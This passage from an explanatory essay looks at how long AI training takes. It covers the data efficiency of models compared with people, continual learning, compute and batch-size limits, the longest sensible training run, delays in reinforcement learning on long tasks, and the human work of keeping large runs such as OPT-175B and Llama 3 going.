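
Children learn from seeing, touching and moving things as well as from words, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model also learns more languages and subjects than any person. The ratio of 75,000 is therefore a poor measure of how inefficient the model is, but it does show that models use far more data than people do, though they learn from it in much less time.

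A model can learn from far more examples than a person needs only where those examples already exist or a computer can generate them. If a person learns to make soufflés in a hundred attempts and an AI chef needed 75,000 times as many, the AI would have to bake 7.5 million soufflés. At an hour each, that would take about 856 years in one oven, or about ten months in a thousand ovens.

### Driving, robots and office work since 2023

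Driving was one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main examples of slow feedback. AlphaZero had mastered chess in hours, but Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had worked on driving for 14 years and had not reached human level. Collecting experience took fleets of cars and billions of dollars, and unusual situations kept turning up. Simulations helped, but a good simulation needs an accurate model of the road, which is much of what the car has to learn.

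Readers of the essay argued about whether self-driving cars learn more slowly than teenagers. One pointed out that teenagers have spent years learning to recognise objects before their first lesson, and was willing to bet that a single training run for a car takes less time than the lessons. The reply was that the slow part is the whole development cycle rather than the training run, because developers have to send cars out, collect data, train on it, and send the cars out again to find what is still missing.

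Both sides have a point because they are measuring different periods. One training run can be short even if the whole cycle takes years. But engineers spent some of Waymo's 14 years working out how to build a self-driving car, and a teenager's driving lessons include no such research. A new car can also receive everything the fleet has learned.

Waymo's cars now drive passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company has published crash data in a journal. Supporters say the data show the cars are far safer than human drivers. Critics reply that the cars stay within areas the company has chosen. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near finished. He said few cars were in service and people in remote centres were still helping them. So the argument was fairly accurate about driving, since the outside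 world slowed the learning a lot and people are still involved.

The argument has held up less well for walking. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that the robot maker Boston Dynamics relied on hand-designed control methods, while a football-playing robot from Google DeepMind had learned in simulation but still tripped on flat floors. By 2025 Boston Dynamics was using reinforcement learning to train its own humanoid robot, Atlas. Simulation suits walking because engineers understand the physics of a moving body well, and thousands of simulated robots can practice at once without damaging hardware. Success at walking is weaker evidence about cooking or nursing, where the materials and the people are much harder to simulate.

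For office work, developers have mostly taken the second option, training on records. Rather like the child in the chair, a language model learns first from recorded text, yet it can write and program. Later practice on tasks that a computer can score has improved it further. The 11-day translation of Bun required programming skills that take people years to acquire.

Other office work has changed more slowly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says this is because models lack abilities they would need to be widely valuable outside coding. Patel calls it an excuse to blame the long time firms take to adopt any new technology, which is a common explanation. Continual learning is plausibly one of the missing abilities. A new employee may be of little use in the first week and very useful after six months, while a model with fixed weights starts each task with the same training.

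### Why a textbook may not be enough

Updating a model's weights as it works usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. So what a model learns on the job normally stays in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) or in files it can look up.

Byrnes thinks this is no substitute for what he calls "real" continual learning. He means the kind of change a person goes through over a twenty-year career, or AlphaZero over a million games. It produces new ways of understanding things, and later learning can build on them without limit. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

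In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers remove everything related to linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then put textbooks on the subject into its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

His reason is that a language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. In linear algebra, concepts build on one another. If understanding a concept takes more steps than the model has layers, a single pass is not enough, and the next pass begins with the same weights. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she reads, so a page that once meant nothing to her makes sense after a few weeks.

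One commenter replied that the model's own writing can carry results from the last layer back to the first. The model could write an explanation of matrices, read it in the next pass and build on it. Byrnes answered that such notes only lengthen the textbook, which already contains good explanations. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought that reinforcement learning might teach later ones to write notes that suit them better than any textbook. The commenter added that models might not need this ability to automate AI research, because people have already worked out most of the concepts.

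A single pass is limited, but it doesn't follow that a long series of passes with good notes must fail, and nobody has tested this. Byrnes gives a strong reason to doubt that such a series would be efficient, and the commenter gives a reason to think that training could improve it.

Another commenter cited a related experiment, in which a network was shown recordings of a second network learning a task and then seemed to learn it faster than its teacher had. Byrnes pointed out that the recordings probably included the teacher's later, better play. Someone who watches a friend discover how to beat an opponent in a video game can win quickly without having learned how to make such discoveries. The commenter agreed. Byrnes suggested that a fair test would be to stop the recordings while the teacher was still improving and see whether the student went on to overtake it.

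### Notes in place of new weights

*When Memories Get Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that models may not need to change their weights on the job. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that it always keeps in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that half fills up in 500 days. By then a new model that can take over the notes and shorten them will probably have come out.

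Current models do this only moderately well. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will use the information. The post suggests training this skill directly by scoring a model on how well later copies perform with its notes, minus a penalty for length. Its author had not tried this.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how much experience helps agents in realistic professional work. More than 50 experts helped build the tasks. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Across 17 combinations of model and supporting software, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7 per cent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

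Ordinary mistakes could account for most of the low completion rate, so the rate alone doesn't show that the agents failed to learn. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24 per cent of tasks and clear about 46 per cent of levels, which is close to the reported result. The gain of 5.3 points is more direct evidence that current agents improve only a little with feedback, and part of that gain may come from having a second try.

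A cleaner way to measure learning is to compare agents that have experience with agents that don't. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this with five series of 100 subtasks. The agent either works through a series in order, saving reusable skills as it goes, or does each subtask independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar idea to machine-learning research, where an agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a solution within a fixed budget. The paper measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it explores and how well it does.

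### Learning from a model's own work

Developers can also put experience into the weights of the next model. One of Byrnes's readers imagined a million copies of a model working for a week each, and a successor that trains on the results a month later. The copies would gather about 19,000 years of experience. This would be less useful than 19,000 consecutive years, because no copy could build on what the others had learned that week. But the successor could build on all of it.

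Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. A model makes mistakes, and if it trains on them, it becomes more confident in them and makes more mistakes. He expects the model to eventually get "dumber and dumber".

A model that trains on its own output can come to give false answers more often. Developers often sample at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely answers more likely. If a model gives a false answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and the true answer 40 per cent, then at a temperature of 0.5 the false answer comes up 69 per cent of the time. If the model trains on this output until it matches it, and then repeats the process, the share of false answers rises to 84 per cent, then 96, and is above 99 after four rounds. The model learns nothing true at a temperature of 1 either, but the share of false answers stays at 60 per cent because the model already matches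 its own output.

The result is very different if something checks the answers. Suppose the model samples at a temperature of 1 and a checker removes nine in ten of the false answers but none of the true ones. The share of true answers then rises from 40 per cent to 87 per cent after one round and to more than 98 per cent after two. The check doesn't have to be perfect, but any false belief it never catches will remain and become more common.

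Another reader similarly replied to Byrnes that agents bring in new information when they run experiments and have people review their work, so training on the results differs from training on raw output. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check a formal proof without human help. Byrnes objects that people developed mathematics for thousands of years without one. This is a good reason to think that people have an ability the models lack, but a model with Lean may not need it to make progress in mathematics.

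In other subjects, the pace of learning depends largely on how long it takes to check a result. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds or minutes, so a million copies of a model could produce a great deal of reliable training material in a week. A new drug may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it works, and the next model can't learn the answer until then.

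## How long training takes on computers

When the training material already exists, or a computer can generate and check it, the length of training comes down to a division:

days = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP/s per chip × share used × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. The formula includes the share used because chips spend part of a run waiting for data and so do less arithmetic than their rated maximum. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, and they run at 40 per cent of that rate. Together they do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days.

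*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses an estimate of about six FLOP per weight per token for training a language model that uses all its weights on every token. Processing the token takes two of the six, and working out how the weights should change takes the other four. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would keep the 100,000 chips busy for ten and a half days.

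Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train an AGI. The argument that training could be very short assumes a total of 10^24 operations, which comes from an estimate of how much computation a person's brain does while they grow up.

### The lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers could afford to train a "transformative model". She defined this by effects rather than abilities, as a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The lowest of her six answers, the lifetime anchor, counts only the computation one brain does while it grows up.

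The mid-range estimate of the brain's computation, which Byrnes also uses, is 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, thirty subjective years (about 10^9 seconds) take about 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra thought training would take more than 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied that figure by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for computers learning less efficiently than brains, and then ruled out the lowest totals. Her median came to about 10^28 FLOP, which would take the 100,000 chips almost eight years. But she gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

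One of her reasons was that 10^24 FLOP was too cheap. AlphaStar's training used a tenth of that in 2019, and the full amount would have cost about $10 million. Several companies could have spent a hundred times more, yet none had produced a transformative model. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes replies that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however much they spend. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is very different from today's neural networks and simple enough for people to understand once they find it.

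Cotra also thought the anchor conflicted with what researchers knew about neural networks. It could hold only if a transformative model were much smaller than a brain and learned from tasks that give feedback within about ten seconds. She doubted that engineers would beat natural selection by so much, and she expected the important tasks to give feedback much more slowly. Byrnes gives the same answer as before, since her evidence about model size and data came from the kind of network that he assumes AGI will not be.

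Cotra and Byrnes disagree most directly about the factor of 1,000. Cotra pointed out that many models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that human-made devices tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need about as much data as a brain. He also thinks the comparison with nature counts the same inefficiency twice, because the 10^15 figure already translates neurons into computer arithmetic. He estimates that hardware simulating a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for a real brain. Another factor of 1,000 would raise that to 200 megawatts, which he considers absurd.

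A commenter pointed out that his energy figure was out of date by a factor of about 1,000, since a single graphics chip could perform 10^15 simple operations a second on 250 watts. The extra factor would then give 250 kilowatts, which isn't absurd. The example therefore no longer supports the objection to double-counting, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

Developers have already trained models with well over 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Llama 3.1 405B used 36 times the lifetime figure. Neither was an AGI, so 10^24 FLOP is not enough with these methods, as Cotra expected. This doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, which is about a method that nobody has, but it means the seven-hour run depends on a future discovery.

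### One brain-like learner by the clock

At the rate of AlphaStar's training, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days. Byrnes did not assume 100,000 chips. If the chips could not exchange signals fast enough, the thirty years might take decades of real time, but he expected most signals to stay within one chip.

Byrnes estimates that nearly all of the remaining traffic comes from short fibres that cross the boundary between two chips' portions of the brain, and that the total is at most about 1.6 × 10^11 messages a second. The supercomputer record for messages a second rose from 2.4 × 10^13 in 2014 to 10^14 in 2021. The 2021 figure is about 600 times the traffic of one brain running at normal speed, or about 35 times if the higher of his two fibre counts is right. A real supercomputer would split the brain among many more than the 400 chips he assumed, which adds boundaries. But even at 35 times human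 speed, thirty years of training would take about ten months, so communication limits seem to give reason to expect months of training but little reason to expect decades.

A single brain-like learner could not complete its upbringing in seven hours on present hardware, because it would have to run at about 40,000 times human speed. The brain takes about a hundred successive steps a second, so each step would have to finish in 250 nanoseconds, but a message between chips takes a microsecond. If each step needs one message, the learner could run at most about 10,000 times faster than a human, and its whole upbringing would take at least 28 hours. Finishing in less than a day would require several copies to learn in parallel and pool their results.

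Byrnes thinks thirty years is a generous estimate, because the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and have not spent every minute learning. He also expects developers to need only one or two full-length runs, with many smaller experiments to settle the details, as he believes happened with GPT-3. He finds it plausible (a probability above 25 per cent) that waiting for training runs would delay AGI by less than five years. At 140 days each, even ten full runs in a row would take 3.8 years.

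### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time, as the division at the start of this section implies, but only up to a point. Extra chips can process a bigger batch of examples for each update of the weights, which makes the direction of the update more accurate. Once the direction is accurate enough, more examples add little, and each update must still finish before the next can begin.

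Engineers call the turning point the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula from earlier work:

improvement per update = greatest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch / batch)

At the critical batch size, each update achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. Doubling the batch raises the improvement to two-thirds of the maximum, so the run needs a quarter fewer updates but 50% more data. Even an infinitely large batch could only halve the number of updates needed at the critical size.

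*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the formula as a useful intuition, not an exact way to calculate the critical size. It describes a more direct method from *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), in which researchers take a partly trained model and try larger and larger batches to find the largest that still does as well as a small batch after the same number of tokens. In OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, the researchers needed 43 per cent fewer updates to slightly outperform an earlier 1-billion-weight model.

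A commenter on Byrnes's essay expected AGI to benefit from enormous batches because its training would mix many complicated tasks. Some theory supports this. The closer a model comes to the truth, the more examples it takes to detect its remaining errors, so better models can use larger batches. The growth rate of the useful batch size is much less certain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the size grows with the sixth root of the computation, so a run a million times larger could use batches only about ten times larger. One study they cite found roughly the cube root instead.

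Each update also takes a minimum amount of time, because it has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, however many chips there are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including the delay between chips. In a model with 100 blocks of two layers, the 400 multiplications take at least 3.6 milliseconds. This minimum matters little today, because one multiplication in a large run may take a millisecond or more. But a longer run needs more updates, and finishing it quickly requires making each update shorter.

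Training could still get much faster. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion weights on 41 trillion tokens. In batches of 4 million tokens, this requires about 10 million updates, which would take ten hours at 3.6 milliseconds each.

Nobody could afford to train that fast, because most of the chips would be idle most of the time. Long before a run reaches the minimum, the links between chips become too slow to keep them supplied. More chips still help at that stage, but with less and less effect: by one of the paper's rules, eight times as many make the run only four times faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that on 2024 technology a three-month run starts to lose efficiency above about 10^28 FLOP and becomes impossible above about 10^31. In their formulas the shortest possible time grows with the square root of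 the computation, which gives these rough figures for other sizes:

| Total computation | On 100,000 chips at 40% | Shortest run without much waste | Absolute minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 22 hours | 27 minutes |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 20 days | 10 hours |
| 10^28 FLOP | 7.9 years | 3 months | 1.9 days |

By this estimate, the seven-hour run is wasteful even for an ordinary neural network, and its owner would do better to use about a third of the chips for 22 hours. The 145-day run could finish in 20 days if the developer had about 720,000 chips instead of 100,000. It takes 145 days because money and supply limit the number of chips.

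The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and perhaps by ten, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their limits on computation only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Many developers also train on more than 20 tokens per weight, which means more updates and a longer minimum training time. Better links between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times larger in the same time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think progress beyond that would require larger useful batches or models with fewer, wider layers, and they warn that both may be hard to achieve.

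A newer result suggests that training may take much longer. The supply of good human writing is limited, so developers may have to train on the same text many times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) tested how this repetition affects the best batch size. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned most from a billion tokens when it went through them 20 times in batches of about 262,000 tokens. Standard formulas for a single pass give batches about three to five times larger. Smaller batches make the direction of each update noisier, which seems to keep the model from memorising the text.

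Small batches also require many more updates, which must run one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. That is as long as a human upbringing, but the delay comes from how the training is structured, not from having to wait for events in the world.

The 20-year prediction is a long extrapolation, though. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights, and the largest collection of text had 3 billion tokens, less than 1/3,000 of the amount in the prediction. The 20 years are also the time needed to reach nearly the best possible result at the size in the prediction. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model, as Min recommends for short deadlines. The best batch size can also change. It doubled for the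 two smaller models when Min reduced memorising in other ways, for instance by packing the documents into new sequences on every pass.

### Why developers do not train for years

A developer with a fixed number of chips could still get a better model by running them for longer. The main reason not to train for years is that someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, will overtake the run.

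Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, put this into a simple model. A developer wants as much computation as possible by a deadline. Starting earlier gives more time, while starting later gives more computation per dollar for each remaining month. If the rate of computation that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a yearly rate g, then a run of length L that ends at the deadline does an amount of computation proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when

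L = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.281 when only hardware improves, which makes the longest sensible training run about 3.6 years. When algorithms also improve, g rises to 0.822 and the limit falls to 1.2 years. Adding growing budgets lowers the limit to 6.5 months.

Algorithms seem to have improved faster than that. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves 1.35-fold. It got a limit of 8.6 months, with a likely range of 6.1 to 14.2. At those rates, a run that starts two years before the deadline achieves less than half as much as one that starts 8.6 months before it. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the limit would fall to 4.6 months, which would affect how often developers retrain their models during a takeoff.

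Several readers of the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* objected that developers save their models regularly during training, so they can stop a run and continue it on better chips, or even with a better method. A run that takes in every improvement need never fall behind. Sevilla and colleagues accept this for chips. In a case added in May 2026, the developer keeps buying new hardware during the run but cannot change the algorithm, and the limit is 10.2 months. This case understates the readers' objection, because some algorithmic improvements work on a half-trained model, though others, such as a new architecture, usually mean starting again.

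*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests the theory on the lengths of real runs. Most of the proposed limits hold, but the data do not support the idea that researchers choose the length this way. This isn't surprising, since developers also have products to release, and a long run gives hardware more time to fail. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta's engineers, training one model on 128 machines, could not go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

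Training runs have still been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training times at the frontier grew about 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 large language models from after 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. The trend would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. On the same trend, a typical frontier run would last about four and a half months in mid-2025 and about seven months in October 2026. Both figures are estimates from the trend, and no developer has announced them as the length of a particular run.

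Training times for notable models have grown by only 1.2 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's figures, which is far slower than other aspects of training. In 2010 a group at Johns Hopkins University spent 21 days training a language model on 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the example above would do that much arithmetic in about a thousandth of a second. Developers have used nearly all of the gain in computing speed to train bigger models, much as Gustafson's colleagues did with their extra processors. The length of a modern run mostly reflects how long developers are willing to wait for the best model they can afford, so a run of several months is poor evidence that training needs that long.

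### Practice on long tasks

The minimum time per update can be much longer in reinforcement learning than the few milliseconds needed when training on text, because an attempt at a task has to finish before its score can change the weights. If each update waits for a task that takes 8 hours, 1,000 successive updates take 333 days. Running ten thousand attempts at once can make each update more accurate, but it doesn't shorten the 333 days.

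Training time here depends heavily on the system's speed. If the system does the 8-hour task in 30 minutes, the thousand updates take 21 days. The saving applies only to the part of the task that the system can speed up. Suppose 2 of the 8 hours are spent waiting for an outside program or a reply, and the system does the other 6 hours of work sixteen times faster. Each attempt then takes about 2 hours and 23 minutes, and the thousand updates take 99 days.

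When an update waits for a whole batch, the slowest attempt determines how long it takes, not the average one. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, a few attempts at agent tasks take far longer than the rest. If one attempt in a hundred took 24 hours instead of 8, a batch of 500 would almost always contain at least one that long, and the 333 days would become nearly 1,000. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) reports the same problem in training agents to operate mobile phones, where attempts vary widely in length and the chips sit idle until the last one ends.

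Developers reduce the waiting by training the model on finished attempts while others are still running, including attempts produced by earlier versions of the model. If each attempt takes eight hours and developers use attempts that began up to eight versions ago, they can update the model every hour. The thousand updates then take about 42 days instead of 333. If the task takes only 30 minutes, they take less than three days.

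The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by its older versions, which may have made mistakes it no longer makes or missed options it would now try. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measured the effect by training a language model with 8 billion weights under different limits on the age of the attempts. Allowing older attempts slowed learning during the first 400 updates. More updates per day therefore don't necessarily mean faster improvement, and the reduction from 333 days to 42 is a best case. The researchers then filtered out attempts that had become too old, which improved results on six sets of mathematics problems while keeping most of the time saved.

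Other systems handle the same trade-off differently. *DORA* (2026) keeps several versions of the model running side by side, so that a long attempt can finish under the version that began it, and limits how far behind the oldest version may fall. Solar Open 2's developers label every token with the version that wrote it and keep a long attempt if enough of its tokens came from recent versions, since throwing it away would waste hours of computing. They also found that short attempts dominate the beginning of an overlapped run because they finish first, so the model could learn that length itself earns a better or worse score. To prevent this, they collect several batches of attempts before making the first update, which brings back some of the waiting.

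Many methods also compare a group of attempts at the same task to judge which were better than average, so the learner has to wait for the whole group to finish. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) removes this wait by learning from one attempt per task as soon as it finishes. One attempt gives a less reliable signal than a group, and much of the method serves to keep training stable. None of these techniques lets an update use the result of an attempt that hasn't ended. If the model has to master one 8-hour lesson before it can begin the next, overlapping does not help.

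Cotra had a related idea, the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. When a model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be scored almost at once, so the horizon can be about one subjective second. If the only score comes at the end of an 8-hour task, the horizon is closer to 28,800 subjective seconds.

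The horizon increases the total FLOP in the formula, whereas the 333 days come from waiting, and a developer can meet the first with more chips but not the second. In *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, the horizon appears as a multiplier on the computation that training requires, with a potentially large effect on forecasts. Epoch AI's summary gives Cotra's estimates for networks with as much processing power as a brain:

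| Horizon, in subjective seconds | Central estimate of training computation | Weight in her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |

With the methods of 2020, even the smallest of these would take the 100,000 chips about 79,000 years. It also exceeds the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for a three-month run on any number of chips. Cotra expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to close the gap over several decades, and her median date was 2050. *Astral Codex Ten*'s retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

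A task's horizon turned out to be a poor guide to how much computation a model needs to become useful at it. Developers train language models first on text, where feedback comes with every token, and have them practise longer tasks only afterwards. The agents that translated Bun did a job that would have taken people months, and nobody had the chips to give them anything like 10^32 FLOP of training. But most of that job consisted of short pieces that could be tested quickly. A task that gives no sign of success until the end, such as running a business for a year, would still provide very little feedback for each hour of practice.

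## How much human work goes into designing and running the training

The arithmetic in the previous section assumes that the chips are running and that the developers know what to run on them. First, people have to find a method, write the software, connect the chips and test the settings on small models. Nearly all the labour comes before the full run begins, and keeping the run going now takes very little human work.

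### From first code to a full-size run

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes estimates how long the engineering would take after someone wrote a first crude program that used the brain's learning algorithm. Engineers would have to rebuild some of the software and chips made for today's neural networks, and some of the workforce would need retraining.

Byrnes bases his estimate on the history of deep learning. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made the method famous, dates from 2012. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software libraries that researchers use to build networks, came out in 2015 and 2016, and Google's first chip for neural networks also dates from 2016. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, OpenAI had GPT-2, with more than a billion weights. Byrnes guesses that a second round of such development would take three to six years. He thinks it would go faster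 because the data centres, the investors and the engineers who know how to divide work among chips would already be there.

Byrnes warns that he doesn't know this history well, and one case is weak evidence anyway. Neural networks were already decades old in 2012, so the estimate depends on what counts as the first working code. Three to six years may also be too long now that AI agents can do much of the programming. But the agents that translated Bun had an existing program to work from and a million checks to pass. Engineers writing the first good library for a new algorithm would have neither, and new chips would still have to be manufactured.

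Byrnes expects one or two full-length training runs, which would add at most about nine months at 140 days each. He thinks engineers can probably repair a half-trained model and carry on, so a flawed run may not be wasted. He finds it plausible that training at industrial scale would start less than ten years after somebody understood the algorithm, and most of that time would be spent on research rather than training.

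The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* uses the same distinction against Bostrom, who had argued that a new AI might become capable very quickly by absorbing a large store of existing data. According to the essay, how long one version takes to learn matters less than how long developers take to work out how to build a better one. This is a good objection to inferring fast progress from fast training alone, at least while people do the designing.

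### Many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, doubts that one discovery would have such a large effect. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who planned to have his team build computer tools and then use them to build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had many of the right ideas decades early, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small ones, which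 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson later compared minds with cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, yet nobody has a deep theory of why it works so well. He thinks a city works mostly because people have got many details right, so a brilliant new design would not suddenly beat all the others. Minds also have many parts that depend on one another, so he expects them to improve gradually too.

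Hanson also took seriously the idea that people would have to supply an AI's knowledge by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that improved its own problem-solving rules for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded from this that AIs learn slowly because they know little. In his next project, Cyc, people wrote out common-sense facts in a logical language so that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI, and Hanson found this reasonable.

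Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced every English word in it with a random string, it might still count and check simple logic, but nothing would connect its other statements to the world. Hanson answered that this was a poor test because the same swap would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, lists Cyc's prospects among the predictions that are fairly easy to judge. Language models got their general knowledge from text people had written for other purposes, so nobody had to enter it fact by fact. But the models did need an enormous amount of content, which is the part of Lenat's view that has held up.

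The evidence on whether AI progress comes mostly from many small insights is mixed. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess using a general learning method and no human games, whereas programmers had spent decades putting chess knowledge into earlier programs by hand. This counts against Hanson, who expects progress to come from small insights but told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view.

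Training Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection AI, took separate human work for different kinds of data and tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers prepared web pages, code and scientific documents separately for the first stage of training. For reinforcement learning, they curated separate tasks in seven fields, including software engineering, web search and professional office work. They used the same basic method in all seven fields but had to work out the details for each.

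If Hanson is right, AGI will take a great deal of labour but not necessarily a long time, because thousands of engineers can work on small improvements at once rather than all being held up, perhaps for years, by a single missing idea. But the work is harder to divide when one improvement has to wait for another, and Hanson's comparison with cities suggests that this happens a lot.

### What small tests miss

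A full run costs too much to repeat often, so developers settle most of the details on small models and extrapolate. This seems to work fairly well for a model's settings, but it works less well for the systems that run the training.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup, describes the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 63 servers with eight chips each. The storage system worked in tests on two to four servers but couldn't keep up with 60. Engineers from five organisations had to look at the same measurements together to find the cause. Training speed, in tokens per second, fell by 22 per cent when the team expanded from 16 servers to 60, and recovered only after repeated tuning. Another fault made the program take more than eight hours to start.

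A faster engineer could have diagnosed these faults sooner, but would still have needed the 60 servers to reproduce the ones that appeared only at that size. This limits how much of the preparation anyone can finish before the large machine exists.

### Keeping a run going

The chips in a large run work in sync, so one failure can stop all of them. Training then resumes from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeats any work done after that copy was saved.

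Meta's training run for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, shows how much human attention such runs once took. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the engineers' full logbook, partly to disclose the "human overhead" of such a project. The logbook is 114 pages long and covers about two months of training.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures on the 992 chips led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least 70 more restarts were automatic. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the run, only 52 to 59 per cent of the time was spent training.

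At times the learning itself also went wrong, and the model's errors began to grow. The engineers would then return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They once tried a different method of updating, but progress soon stalled and they changed back. Somebody had to notice the problem, then guess the cause and choose a remedy while the run was paused.

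Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of that run. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. Significant manual intervention was needed only three times. More than 90 per cent of the run's time still went to useful training, and nobody had to step in to stop the model's errors from growing.

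| Run | Chips | Period | Unplanned stops or recoveries | Cases that needed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 2 months | About 105 restarts after hardware failures | At least 35 |
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions | 3 "significant" ones |
| Solar Open | 504, including spares | 73 days | 21 recoveries | 17 |

Per chip per day of running, OPT had three to four times as many unplanned stops as Llama 3, but about 165 times as many that needed people. The second figure is probably too high, because Meta may have left minor repairs out of its count of "significant" ones for Llama 3. Even so, more reliable hardware can explain only a small part of the difference. Meta's engineers had automated most of the work of finding faults and restarting.

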